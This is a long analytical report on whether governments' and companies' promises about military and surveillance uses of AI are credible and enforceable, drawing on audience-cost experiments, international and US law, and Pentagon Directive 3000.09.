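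An earlier experiment, reported in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021), supports the idea that a record of restraint helps. Cebul and colleagues argue that a threat works only if the target believes that giving in will spare it, and that many American threats have failed for lack of such an assurance. Before he dismantled Libya's nuclear programme, Muammar Gaddafi repeatedly sought promises that Washington would not try to overthrow him. He got them, but in 2011 the United States intervened against his regime, which Cebul and colleagues say arguably broke the promise.

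In an experiment by Cebul and colleagues, Americans imagined a confrontation with China and judged whether China would keep contesting the US military presence even if the United States accepted its demand. According to their supplement, a history of restraint made China's assurance about 0.34 points more credible on a five-point scale, while greater Chinese power made it about 0.18 points less credible. The second finding fits Patell and Guest's worry about a state with a commanding lead in AI.

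In this experiment, the version of China that had broken its word had also behaved more aggressively, so respondents may have reacted to the aggression and not to the broken promise. The 2024 design avoids this flaw because the military build-up was the same whether or not respondents heard about an earlier commitment. But respondents were told outright that the build-up could count as a violation, whereas outside a survey the accused government would deny it.

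### Whether listeners expect the punishment

A promise that ties a leader's hands persuades a listener only if the listener knows the leader would be penalized for breaking it. In a 2016 experiment, Quek found that determined players accepted sunk costs to show their resolve, but observers did not find their threats any more credible. Audience costs might fail in the same way if voters are ready to punish a leader but foreigners are unaware of it.

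Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested whether Americans expect a foreign public to disapprove of a leader who makes an empty threat. They surveyed 1,404 Americans in October 2025. In the survey's scenario, Country A objects to an American military base in a neighbouring country. Its leader either makes no threat or threatens to remove the base by force, and in both cases takes no military action when the United States keeps the base. The share of respondents who expected Country A's people to approve of their leader's handling of the situation was 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat than after no threat.

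It made no clear difference whether Country A was a democracy. Expected approval fell by 27.1 points for an elected government and by 30.0 for a dictator, and the threat raised respondents' likelihood of expecting an attack by 21.8 and 23.7 points respectively. Many scholars had assumed that democracies could commit themselves more firmly because their voters can remove a leader. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, had already argued that this view underrates the penalties that leaders face in other kinds of state. If Takei and colleagues are right, foreigners won't find an American commitment more credible than a Chinese one merely because only the United States holds competitive elections.

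Their experiment tests only threats, however. It does not show that foreigners would expect a similar reaction to a broken promise of restraint, which Americans themselves may not punish. Country A's leader looked weak as well as inconsistent, while a leader who deploys a forbidden weapon may look strong.

### What people are punishing

When people disapprove of a leader for breaking a promise, they may be objecting to the new policy rather than the broken promise. Chaudoin separated the two in *Promises or policies?* with an experiment on trade agreements. People who already had an opinion on free trade reacted little to the news that their leader had broken an agreement, and only those with no opinion cared about the inconsistency. In *Trade Rage*, Clark (2021) found that Americans punished a president for threatening to raise tariffs but generally supported backing down, apparently because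 they didn't want to pay higher prices.

If attitudes to AI work in the same way, breaking a pledge about weapons or surveillance adds less political damage than it seems to. Opponents of autonomous weapons would be angry about a deployment even without a promise, and supporters would welcome it despite one. The added damage would come mostly from people with no view on the subject, who are probably also the least likely to hear about the broken promise.

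People may also be judging competence. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, describes an experiment in which some Americans read about their own president backing down and others about a foreign leader doing so. They disapproved of the foreign leader too, which concern for their own country's reputation would not explain. One of the study's two researchers concludes in the post that citizens care more about whether a leader seems competent than about the national reputation, and that earlier experiments overestimated audience costs. If so, a government that breaks an assurance skilfully, with a plausible reason and a good result, might lose very little.

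*Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) tested whether a president's own supporters are more forgiving, which would weaken the penalty further. The study took place during the presidential transition of 2016 and named the leader who made an empty threat as Donald Trump, Barack Obama or simply "the President". Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally, and the basic pattern was the same whichever leader was named. Both Trump and Obama could reduce the penalty by saying that backing down was in America's interest, and even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted this explanation from him.

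That is encouraging for anyone relying on voters to enforce a promise, but it concerns empty threats, and other work finds that party matters more. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck, 2011) reported two large survey experiments in which party cues strongly affected how the public reacted to the outcome of a crisis. It also pointed out that Tomz had shown that audience costs exist but had not compared them with the political cost of going to war. A president who would lose 16 points by backing down and 20 by fighting would still back down. No experiment has compared the penalty for breaking an assurance with the gain from breaking it.

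### What happened in real crises

Scholars who have looked for audience costs in history have found few. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) reviewed crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis, the China-India war and the Iran hostage crisis. They found hardly any in which a leader's fear of punishment for an empty threat played a significant part.

Leaders mostly avoided the problem by keeping their threats vague. When they wanted to retreat, they could say that the opponent had not done what they warned against, or that a minor measure, such as boycotting the Olympics, had already carried out the threat. Their publics cared more about a policy's results than about whether it matched earlier statements. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. In the few cases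 where audience costs appeared, the public already favoured a hard line and had pressed the leader to make the threat.

By analogy, a government that breaks a promise not to use AI for surveillance would probably face the most punishment where the public already objects to surveillance and has demanded the promise. The promise would still have some use there, since critics could quote it as a standard. It would do much less to restrain a government whose voters wanted the programme.

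Trachtenberg's *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012) adds that opponents ignore such commitments even when leaders make them. Its evidence suggests that during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave little serious thought to the political damage President Kennedy would suffer at home if he retreated. Fearon had used Kennedy's televised speech in that crisis to illustrate how a leader ties his hands. In the same year, Downes and Sechser questioned whether democracies' threats succeed more often than those of other states, which they should if elections make threats more believable.

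Defenders of the theory answer that the historical record is misleading because leaders choose which promises to make and which to break. Suppose half of all leaders would lose 30 points of approval by breaking their word and half would lose only 2. If only leaders in the second group break their word, a historian who studies broken promises will find an average penalty of 2 points and miss the 30-point penalty that deterred the others. Takei and colleagues describe a related effect among opponents, who tend to give way early to a state that would suffer heavily for backing down. As a result, the cases that would show audience costs most clearly never become crises.

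Slantchev (2012) replies more directly to Trachtenberg in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*. He objects that Trachtenberg overlooked how the theory had developed since 1994 and that the evidence in many of Trachtenberg's cases is unpersuasive. He also argues that the theory does not predict which kind of regime can generate larger audience costs, so evidence that democracies do poorly at this would not refute it.

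The selection argument is sound, and it applies to assurances too. In the small model, speakers who would lose by making a false promise stay silent, so a list of broken promises would come from speakers who expected to escape punishment. But the argument also makes the theory hard to disprove from history, because it can explain almost any absence of punishment, and it doesn't provide the missing evidence that audience costs are large.

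To get around this difficulty, *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* estimates the costs for each country from the whole pattern of disputes, including those that countries avoided. It finds that a free press, the rules for appointing and removing leaders, and long-standing rivalries all affect the size of the costs. Higher costs encourage a country to start disputes, since it can commit itself to standing firm, but they also discourage its opponents, and the net result is more peace. These estimates depend on the paper's model of bargaining. Still, the finding about the press makes sense for assurances, because citizens can't punish a broken assurance if no one is free to report it.

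### Weapons, surveillance and companies

None of these experiments concerned AI, and there seems to be no published experiment on how people react when a government breaks a promise about autonomous weapons or surveillance. Results about sending troops may not carry over. Voters could be angrier about a secret search of citizens' records than about a distant war, because the search affects them directly. They could be more forgiving about a new targeting system if it puts fewer of their country's soldiers at risk.

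Every respondent in the experiments also learns what the leader promised and did, so the experiments measure something like *C* in the small model, with the detection probability fixed at 1. Even the 12-point drop that Levy and colleagues found was in survey approval, measured minutes after respondents read a story, and doesn't show that a leader would lose office.

The relevant research on companies comes from marketing. In *Corporate Hypocrisy*, Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) found that consumers thought a firm more hypocritical when it announced its standards before its contrary conduct came to light than when it announced them afterwards. Stating its principles could therefore leave a firm worse off than saying nothing. How abstractly a firm stated its standards also affected how hypocritical it seemed. These findings suggest that a company can suffer for breaking an ethical pledge, and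 that careful drafting can reduce the damage.

But customers who think less of a firm may still stay with it, especially if they depend on its software. Real protests don't settle how much a broken promise hurts a firm either. Google's staff objected to a Pentagon contract in 2018, and ChatGPT users quit the service over another in early 2026, but many of them may have disliked the contracts themselves, regardless of what the companies had said before.

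A supplier that sells mainly to armed forces or police could gain more business than it loses by breaking a pledge to restrict how its AI is used, because its largest customer may be the one asking it to drop the restriction.

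## Which public statements already have legal consequences?

A court or regulator can sometimes punish a broken assurance even if voters and customers don't, and even after the leader who made it has left. But it can do so only if the statement meets a legal test and someone with the right to bring a case can prove what the speaker did. The tests differ for states, government agencies and companies.

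### When a state's word binds it

A state can bind itself under international law with a public statement alone. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974). Australia had asked the court to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. The court decided New Zealand's parallel claim, *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)* (1974), on the same day. France refused to appear, but in June 1974 the French president's office announced that France would be ready to move its tests underground after that summer's series. Over the next few months, the president and two ministers said publicly that the atmospheric tests were ending.

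The International Court of Justice held that such a declaration creates a legal obligation if the state makes it publicly and intends to be bound by it. Other states don't have to accept the promise or give anything in return. The judges inferred France's intention from its leaders' statements and the circumstances, since France must have expected other governments to rely on its words. By nine votes to six, they concluded that Australia already had what it wanted, so they had nothing left to decide.

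French officials had never said they were accepting a legal duty, so the judges were generous in inferring one. They may have had a practical reason for doing so. *Word Made Law*, a commentary on the two judgments, points out that the court avoided ruling on whether the tests were illegal, and that nuclear powers might well have ignored an unfavourable decision. By treating France's statements as binding, the judges could hold France to a policy it had already chosen.

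The court has since been stricter. In 1986 it ruled that Mali's president had not bound his country when he said in an interview that his government would accept a commission's ruling on a disputed border, even if the line ran through the capital. One reason was that Mali and its neighbour could easily have signed a formal agreement instead. In 2006 the court declined to hold Rwanda to its justice minister's statement that the country would soon withdraw its reservations to human rights treaties, because she had not been specific enough.

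The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, condensed the law into ten *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006). Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind their countries, while other officials can do so only in areas where they have authority. The promise must be clear and specific, and judges should resolve any doubt in favour of the narrower obligation. A state can't revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on any terms the state set for revocation, how far others have relied on the promise, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. Withdrawing a promise can therefore be unlawful in itself, even if it does the government little political harm.

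The rule is hard to enforce. Only another state can sue, and only if both states have accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. If the suing state wins, the court can declare a breach, order the other state to stop and award compensation. But of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only the United Kingdom accepts the court's jurisdiction in general, and since 2017 it has excluded most disputes about nuclear weapons.

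A state that does get to court can still find that the promise was too narrow. When France announced a new series of underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen its case. The court refused, because its 1974 judgment had dealt only with tests in the atmosphere.

### A nuclear pledge put to the test

In 2022, the United States, the United Kingdom and France promised in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they "will maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. If the promise is binding, none of them may leave the decision to launch entirely to a machine.

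The pledge easily meets some parts of the test. The three governments published it, addressed it to the treaty's other members and submitted it through diplomats who speak for them on such matters. It is also fairly specific. A fully automated launch would plainly break it, although people could argue about which actions are "critical" or how much "involvement" is enough.

It is hard to show that the three governments intended to be legally bound. They presented the pledge as consistent with long-standing policy and included it in a list of "principles and responsible practices", which reads more like a description of how they already behave than the acceptance of a new duty. They could also have made a treaty, and the availability of that option counted against finding a binding promise in the Mali case. The pledge is therefore probably not binding, though the argument that it is would be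 stronger if another nuclear power had changed its own forces in reliance on it.

Governments often make clear that a promise isn't legally binding by drafting it as a political commitment. The US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* of 2023 is one example. It lists what states "should" do, and the State Department described its guidelines as non-binding. No state could sue another for ignoring it, so any penalty would have to be political. The signatories may still be sincere, since a government might choose this form because it can agree to it quickly and without a vote in its legislature.

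### Agencies and their own rules

American courts sometimes make a government agency follow rules it wrote for itself, a principle called the Accardi doctrine after *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954). Joseph Accardi, who faced deportation, had asked an immigration board to let him stay. The regulations left the decision to the board's judgment, but Accardi said the attorney general had already circulated a list of "unsavory characters" he wanted to deport, with Accardi's name on it. The Supreme Court held that the attorney general could not dictate the board's decision while the regulations stood, and that Accardi was entitled to a new hearing if he could prove his claim.

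To use the doctrine today, a person generally has to show that the agency broke a binding rule, and either that the rule existed to protect people like them or that the breach seriously harmed their case. They also need a law that lets them sue, usually the Administrative Procedure Act. Under that act, a judge can set aside an agency's final decision or order the agency to decide again, but can't award damages.

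Formal regulations are the most reliable basis for a legal claim, but judges have occasionally enforced internal directives too. In *Damus v. Nielsen* (2018), a federal judge in Washington ordered immigration officials to follow a 2009 directive on when to release asylum seekers from detention. The claimants were in custody and knew how officials had treated them, and the directive set out the individual assessment each should have received.

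People under surveillance are in a worse position. In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), a tax agent had secretly recorded meetings with Caceres, who was accused of trying to bribe him. The agent did not have the approval that the tax agency's manual required. The Supreme Court still allowed prosecutors to use the recordings, because neither the Constitution nor any statute required the approval and Caceres had not relied on the manual. The justices also worried that agencies would write fewer rules if courts threw out evidence whenever an agency broke its own. The same trade-off appeared in the small model, where a harsh penalty could discourage honest speakers from promising anything.

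Most people who are searched in secret never get as far as Caceres did, because they can't show that they were searched. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law that they believed exposed their calls and emails with people abroad. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four because the challengers couldn't prove that the government would intercept their communications. A low detection probability may therefore also stop claimants from starting a case, because they have no evidence of a breach.

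Directive 3000.09 would be harder still for outsiders to enforce. It sets rules for Pentagon staff on designing, testing and approving weapons, and grants outsiders no hearing or other benefit. If the Pentagon skipped a required review and the weapon then injured a foreign civilian, the civilian would probably have no claim based on the directive. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't cover military authority exercised in the field in wartime, and judges are reluctant to second-guess a decision to attack. In *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries v. United States* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to hear claims from the owners of a Sudanese factory destroyed by American missiles in 1998. An officer who ignored the directive might still face discipline, and Congress could hold hearings.

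The Accardi doctrine also lets an agency change its rules. The agency must follow a rule while it is in force, but the Pentagon could revise the directive and then do what the old text prohibited.

### Broken promises to customers

A company that makes a public promise faces more legal risk, especially if it sells to consumers. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive commercial practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, asks whether a statement or omission is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, and whether it is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

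It applied this test to facial recognition in its case against Everalbum, the maker of the photo-storage app Ever. According to the FTC's 2021 complaint, the company told users that it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. For most users it was already on, and they couldn't turn it off. Everalbum also used some of their photos to develop facial recognition technology. NBC News had reported in 2019 that the company was offering this technology to police and armed forces. Everalbum settled without paying a fine, but it had to delete the models and algorithms it had built with the photos. In terms of the small model, the settlement took back part of *B*, the gain from the forbidden use.

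A first violation seldom leads to a large payment. In 2021 the Supreme Court removed the FTC's main way to win refunds for customers, and the agency can generally seek fines only after a company has broken an earlier order or a specific rule. By contrast, Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated a 2012 privacy order, partly by misleading users about facial recognition.

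It is less clear how Section 5 applies to a promise about military use. During its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wrote that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and that it would "not knowingly provide" a product that put soldiers and civilians at risk. If Anthropic secretly supplied a system for such weapons anyway, the FTC would have to show that the promise had influenced customers. It could point to the people who moved from ChatGPT to Claude after OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. Anthropic could reply that it hadn't acted "knowingly", or that customers had come for other reasons.

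If Anthropic openly dropped the limit, a case would be weaker still. A company can usually change its policy for the future, as long as it meant what it said at the time. Personal data is an exception, because the FTC has taken action against companies that applied a looser privacy policy to information they had already collected under a stricter one. A promise not to sell to an army has no similar protection.

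Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so its priorities matter. In July 2025 the Trump administration told it to review past orders that might burden AI innovation. That December the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool it had accused of helping users produce fake reviews. But the agency still acted against false claims about AI products. In August 2025 it finalized an order against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, tests had found it only 53% accurate. A December 2025 executive order gave the agency 90 days to explain how the law on deception applies to AI models. The executive order mainly targeted state laws that might require models to alter truthful answers, and had little to do with broken promises by AI companies.

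These decisions suggest that the FTC would still pursue a company for lying to its customers. But if a company helped the federal government by secretly breaking a military or surveillance pledge, the FTC, itself a federal agency, would have to decide whether to sue. President Trump removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and a commission without members from the other party may be less willing to expose something the administration had asked for.

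Some state consumer laws allow private lawsuits. *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) is the closest precedent for an ethical pledge. Nike had defended itself in press releases and letters against reports of poor conditions in its suppliers' factories, and a Californian activist sued, alleging that its statements were false. California's highest court held that a company's factual statements about its own operations could count as commercial speech, which false-advertising law covers, even when they were part of a public debate. The parties settled before trial. California has since limited such suits to people who lost money or property, so a customer would now need to show that the promise had led them to pay for something.

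### What a company tells investors

Investors can sue for larger sums. Under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, they must show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something material. They must also show that they relied on the statement when they bought or sold securities, and lost money because of it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can bring its own cases and seek fines.

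Many lawsuits over ethical pledges fail early because judges treat the pledges as puffery, meaning praise or aspiration too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Hewlett-Packard publicly promoted its code of conduct before its chief executive resigned in 2010 over breaches of it. Shareholders sued, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the code was "inherently aspirational" and that the company had not guaranteed everyone would follow it.

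Statements of specific fact can have legal consequences. Massey Energy, a coal company, had told investors that safety came first and had cited its low accident rate. In 2010 an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people, and its share price fell. Investors sued, a federal judge let the case go ahead in 2012, and it later settled for $265 million. By the same reasoning, "we are committed to responsible AI" would probably be puffery, while "no police force uses our facial recognition system" is a claim that investors could prove false.

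A promise about the future can also be fraudulent if the speaker never intends to keep it. In *Wharf (Holdings) v. United International Holdings* (2001), a Hong Kong company had sold an option to buy shares while secretly planning not to honour it. The Supreme Court held that this was securities fraud. The ruling covers the opportunist in the small model, who plans from the start to break the promise, but not a restrained speaker whose *B* rises later, because that speaker intended to keep the promise when making it.

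Investors must also show a financial loss, so securities law punishes a breach only if they lose money from it. If a supplier secretly breaks a promise not to work on autonomous weapons and military sales raise its share price, shareholders who keep their shares have nothing to recover.

### Anthropic's share offering

Liability is strictest when a company first sells its shares to the public. The company has to file a registration statement, which describes its business and risks, with the SEC. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a buyer can sue over a material falsehood or misleading omission in that document without proving that the company knew about it. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, unless they made a reasonable investigation. The law gives forward-looking statements some protection in later filings, but not in an initial public offering.

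An opinion is harder to challenge in court than a statement of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), investors sued a pharmacy company that had said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. But it can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts showing that the opinion lacks the basis they would expect.

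In November Anthropic (2026) and some of its existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, under a registration statement that took effect on the 18th. The company sold all but about 24 million of them. Section 11 damages start from the price the buyer paid, capped at the offering price, minus the share's value when the buyer sues. If the shares had fallen to $70 by then, the claim would be $13 a share, or about $12.7 billion if it covered every share in the offering. The company could reduce that by proving that something other than the falsehood caused part of the fall. Even so, few audience costs could be nearly as large.

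Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that in the version of its S-1 made public in October, Anthropic warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended. Customers might delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts. Anthropic also warned that authoritarian governments could use AI to build surveillance states, and said it was committed to working with free societies to counteract this. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, Anthropic cautioned that its views on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Earlier in October, Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) had reported a similar warning about lost revenue.

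In these passages, the company tells investors what its limits might cost them, but it doesn't promise to keep those limits. The commitment to free societies is broad enough that a court would probably call it puffery. Anthropic was much firmer in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, published during the dispute, where it wrote that no punishment "will change our position" on mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. But it made that statement on its website, where Section 11 doesn't apply, months before the offering.

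The warnings could still create some liability. Courts have allowed claims against companies that described a risk as hypothetical when it had already come true. If Anthropic had secretly lifted its limits before the offering, investors could argue that its account of the dispute was misleading because it implied that the limits were still in place. They would have a much weaker case if the company lifted the limits a year after the offering, because liability under Section 11 depends on whether the registration statement, as amended, was accurate on the day it took effect.

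### From a speech to an offering document

The table ranks kinds of statement from least to most legal exposure under the law described here. The order is approximate, because a precise promise in a speech can carry more legal risk than a vague sentence in a formal filing.

| Kind of statement | Who could act on a breach | Likely remedy | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official's speech or political declaration | Usually nobody | None | No intention to be legally bound |
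| Company's general statement of ethics | Usually nobody | None | Puffery |
| Agency's internal directive | Occasionally, a person it was meant to protect | Order to follow the directive | No right to sue, or no proof of harm |
| State's clear public undertaking | Another state | Declaration of breach, order to stop, compensation | The court's jurisdiction |
| Agency's formal regulation | A person harmed by the breach | New decision or hearing | The agency can change the rule |
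| Company's specific promise to customers | FTC, state authorities, sometimes customers | Court or agency order, deletion of data and models, later fines | Proof that the promise mattered to customers |
| Company's specific claim to investors | Investors, SEC | Damages, fines | Proof of knowledge or recklessness, and of loss |
| Factual claim in a share-offering document | Buyers of the shares, SEC | Damages without proof of intent | The claim must have been false or misleading when the document took effect |

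## What have governments promised about autonomous weapons, and have they kept to it?

Governments have made most of their promises about autonomous weapons in directives, political declarations and summit texts, which courts can rarely enforce. People therefore have to judge these promises by their wording and by what governments have done since. The American directive is the most detailed, and even Pentagon officials describe it incorrectly.

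### What Directive 3000.09 asks for

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) introduced the requirement to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the 2023 revision kept it almost unchanged. Even officers and officials have misread it as requiring a human to approve each strike. In February 2021 Marc Pelini, a US colonel working on defences against drones, said that Pentagon policy required a human to authorize the engagement. He was "simply wrong", according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. In June 2026, three years after the revision, a Pentagon official still claimed that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

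The directive contains no such rule, and it sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapons. A commander can exercise the human judgment earlier, when deciding where to send the weapon, for how long and against what. If the weapon can't finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or ask for more input. For example, a commander might release a drone over a stretch of sea for thirty minutes to attack any warship of a listed class. If senior officials had approved the drone, this could comply with the directive even if nobody saw the ship before the drone struck it.

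Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon's revision of the directive, told Breaking Defense and other reporters in January 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The official's assurance in 2026 therefore went further than the directive. US forces could stop approving individual strikes without breaking the directive, though doing so would contradict what the official said.

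### Review, exemptions and waivers

The directive's main safeguard is a senior review, which an autonomous weapon must normally pass twice. Before formal development, the weapon needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before it enters service, it needs approval again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

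At the development stage, these officials check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that the developer has a testing plan and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before the weapon enters service, they look for evidence that it performs reliably under realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat it. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

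The largest of several exemptions from senior review covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in on a particular group of tanks chosen by an operator is exempt, even if nobody can steer it after launch. A missile with the same hardware but software that searches for any tank of that model would need review, because the directive treats a model of tank as a general class, not a selected target.

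Other exemptions cover supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or uncrewed vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming, are also exempt. The directive doesn't apply at all to mines, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons.

That last exclusion has become more important as armed forces adopt AI for planning. Software that proposes targets to an officer is not obviously a weapon, and if the officer accepts a proposed target, the missile fired at it is attacking a target selected by an operator. NOTUS reported that systems such as Claude and ChatGPT can help troops identify likely targets in conflicts like the war with Iran. CSIS argued in 2026 that the Pentagon should treat software that combines sensor data, selects targets and determines when to strike as a weapon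 system itself. The present text does not require senior review if a human chooses every target, even from a list generated by software.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The general rule about human judgment still applies when the review is waived. Under a law summarized by AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver, but the public has no right to the same notice. The notice must give the Pentagon's reasons, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver is expected to last.

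The directive also permits exports through existing approval procedures. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the United States loses exclusive control over weapons it exports, so a buyer could use them with less human judgment than American policy requires.

### A clean record that is hard to read

Nobody has publicly shown that the Pentagon broke the directive, but there is very little evidence either way. In 2019 the Pentagon indicated that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, according to Breaking Defense. Horowitz confirmed before the 2023 revision that no part of the department had triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Breaking Defense wrote that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or that every weapon that did had received a waiver.

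Since then the Pentagon has said less. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. The Pentagon may have good military reasons for this, since naming a weapon under review would tell rivals what the United States is building. But no outsider can point to a weapon that the review delayed, changed or stopped, so the public record doesn't show whether the rule has ever made the Pentagon give up anything.

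### The January memorandum and the overdue rewrite

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior leaders an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). In it, he ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, Defense One (2026) reported. This language lets the government use an AI system for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the supplier.

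The instruction removes one check on autonomous weapons, though it leaves Directive 3000.09 in place and doesn't order anyone to build them. A supplier whose contract ruled out autonomous weapons could object if the Pentagon built one with its system. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the supplier can object only to illegal uses. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive civilian harm, but no American statute or treaty in force bans autonomous weapons as such. The directive is policy, not law, so a use that violated it might still be lawful, and the clause alone would then give the supplier no right to refuse. The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic accept such terms led to their public dispute.

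Hegseth's strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The senior review is a non-statutory requirement, so the board could presumably waive it. Congress might not be told of such a waiver, because the notification law covers waivers issued under the directive, and the board could argue that its power comes from the January strategy instead.

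The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, set the 90-day deadline for updating the directive. President Trump wanted the new text to support the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The order contains no instruction to keep or drop the phrase about human judgment. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new text by early December. The 2023 version therefore seems to remain in force, although a replacement is due.

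While the Pentagon rewrites its own promise, it also has more to gain from autonomy, so *B*, the gain from the restricted use in the small model, is rising. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that Hegseth's team aims to have a new command for drones and robotic weapons ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027. The command's mission includes building cheap uncrewed systems at scale. Creating it requires legislation, but the team's leaders wrote that if Congress didn't act, the secretary could delegate the authority he already had.

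Congress may write part of that promise into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate panel's draft defence act that would require the review, ways for operators to supervise and stop a weapon, records of how it selected targets, and a register of failures and near misses. The draft also largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to take full advantage of them. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion.

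### What governments have told one another

The international statements are even less detailed than the directive. The table lists what each statement rules out and what a government could still do without contradicting it.

| Statement | What it rules out | What it leaves open | Who can drop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | Nothing outright; states should test systems, train users and be able to switch off a system that misbehaves | Any autonomous weapon a state considers lawful and well tested | Each endorsing state |
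| REAIM summit texts, 2023–2026 | Nothing outright; humans should remain responsible | Any weapon for which some person stays accountable | Each endorsing state |
| UN General Assembly resolutions, 2023–2025 | Nothing; they express concern and call for talks | All existing weapons and programmes | Nobody needs to, since they don't bind states |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Giving a machine the decision to use nuclear weapons | AI in early warning, in advice to leaders and in delivery systems | Either government |
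| China's position, 2022 | Weapons with five extreme features at once | Weapons that lack any one of them | The Chinese government |
| Russia's position | Nothing beyond existing law | Whatever form of human control a state chooses | The Russian government |

The Political Declaration shows how drafters can give up precision to gain support. The version the State Department launched in February 2023 included a commitment to human control over decisions about using nuclear weapons and a reference to "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the revised version of November 2023 contained neither. Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by late 2024. Its commitments are mostly sound engineering practice that a competent army would want anyway.

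REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of summits that began in The Hague in February 2023. The United States and China both supported the first summit's call to action for responsible use, which did not define the term. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states endorsed a somewhat more concrete "blueprint", but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating states signed non-binding principles, and the United States and China both declined.

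It is odd for a government to refuse a promise it could break with almost no consequences. It might dislike the hosts, the forum or the precedent, or it might expect to want the freedom that the text appears to limit. The refusals in A Coruña show that the two governments whose assurances matter most to other armed forces no longer saw enough benefit in giving even a weak one, though they don't show which of these was the main reason.

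American votes at the United Nations changed in the same direction. In December 2023 the General Assembly voted 152 to 4 for a resolution that expressed concern about autonomous weapons and asked the secretary-general to collect states' views. The United States voted for it, while Russia and India voted against. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 156 to 5 for a resolution that urged progress towards a possible treaty. This time the United States voted against, as did Russia. The change didn't break a promise, because voting for a resolution doesn't commit a government to vote the same way later.

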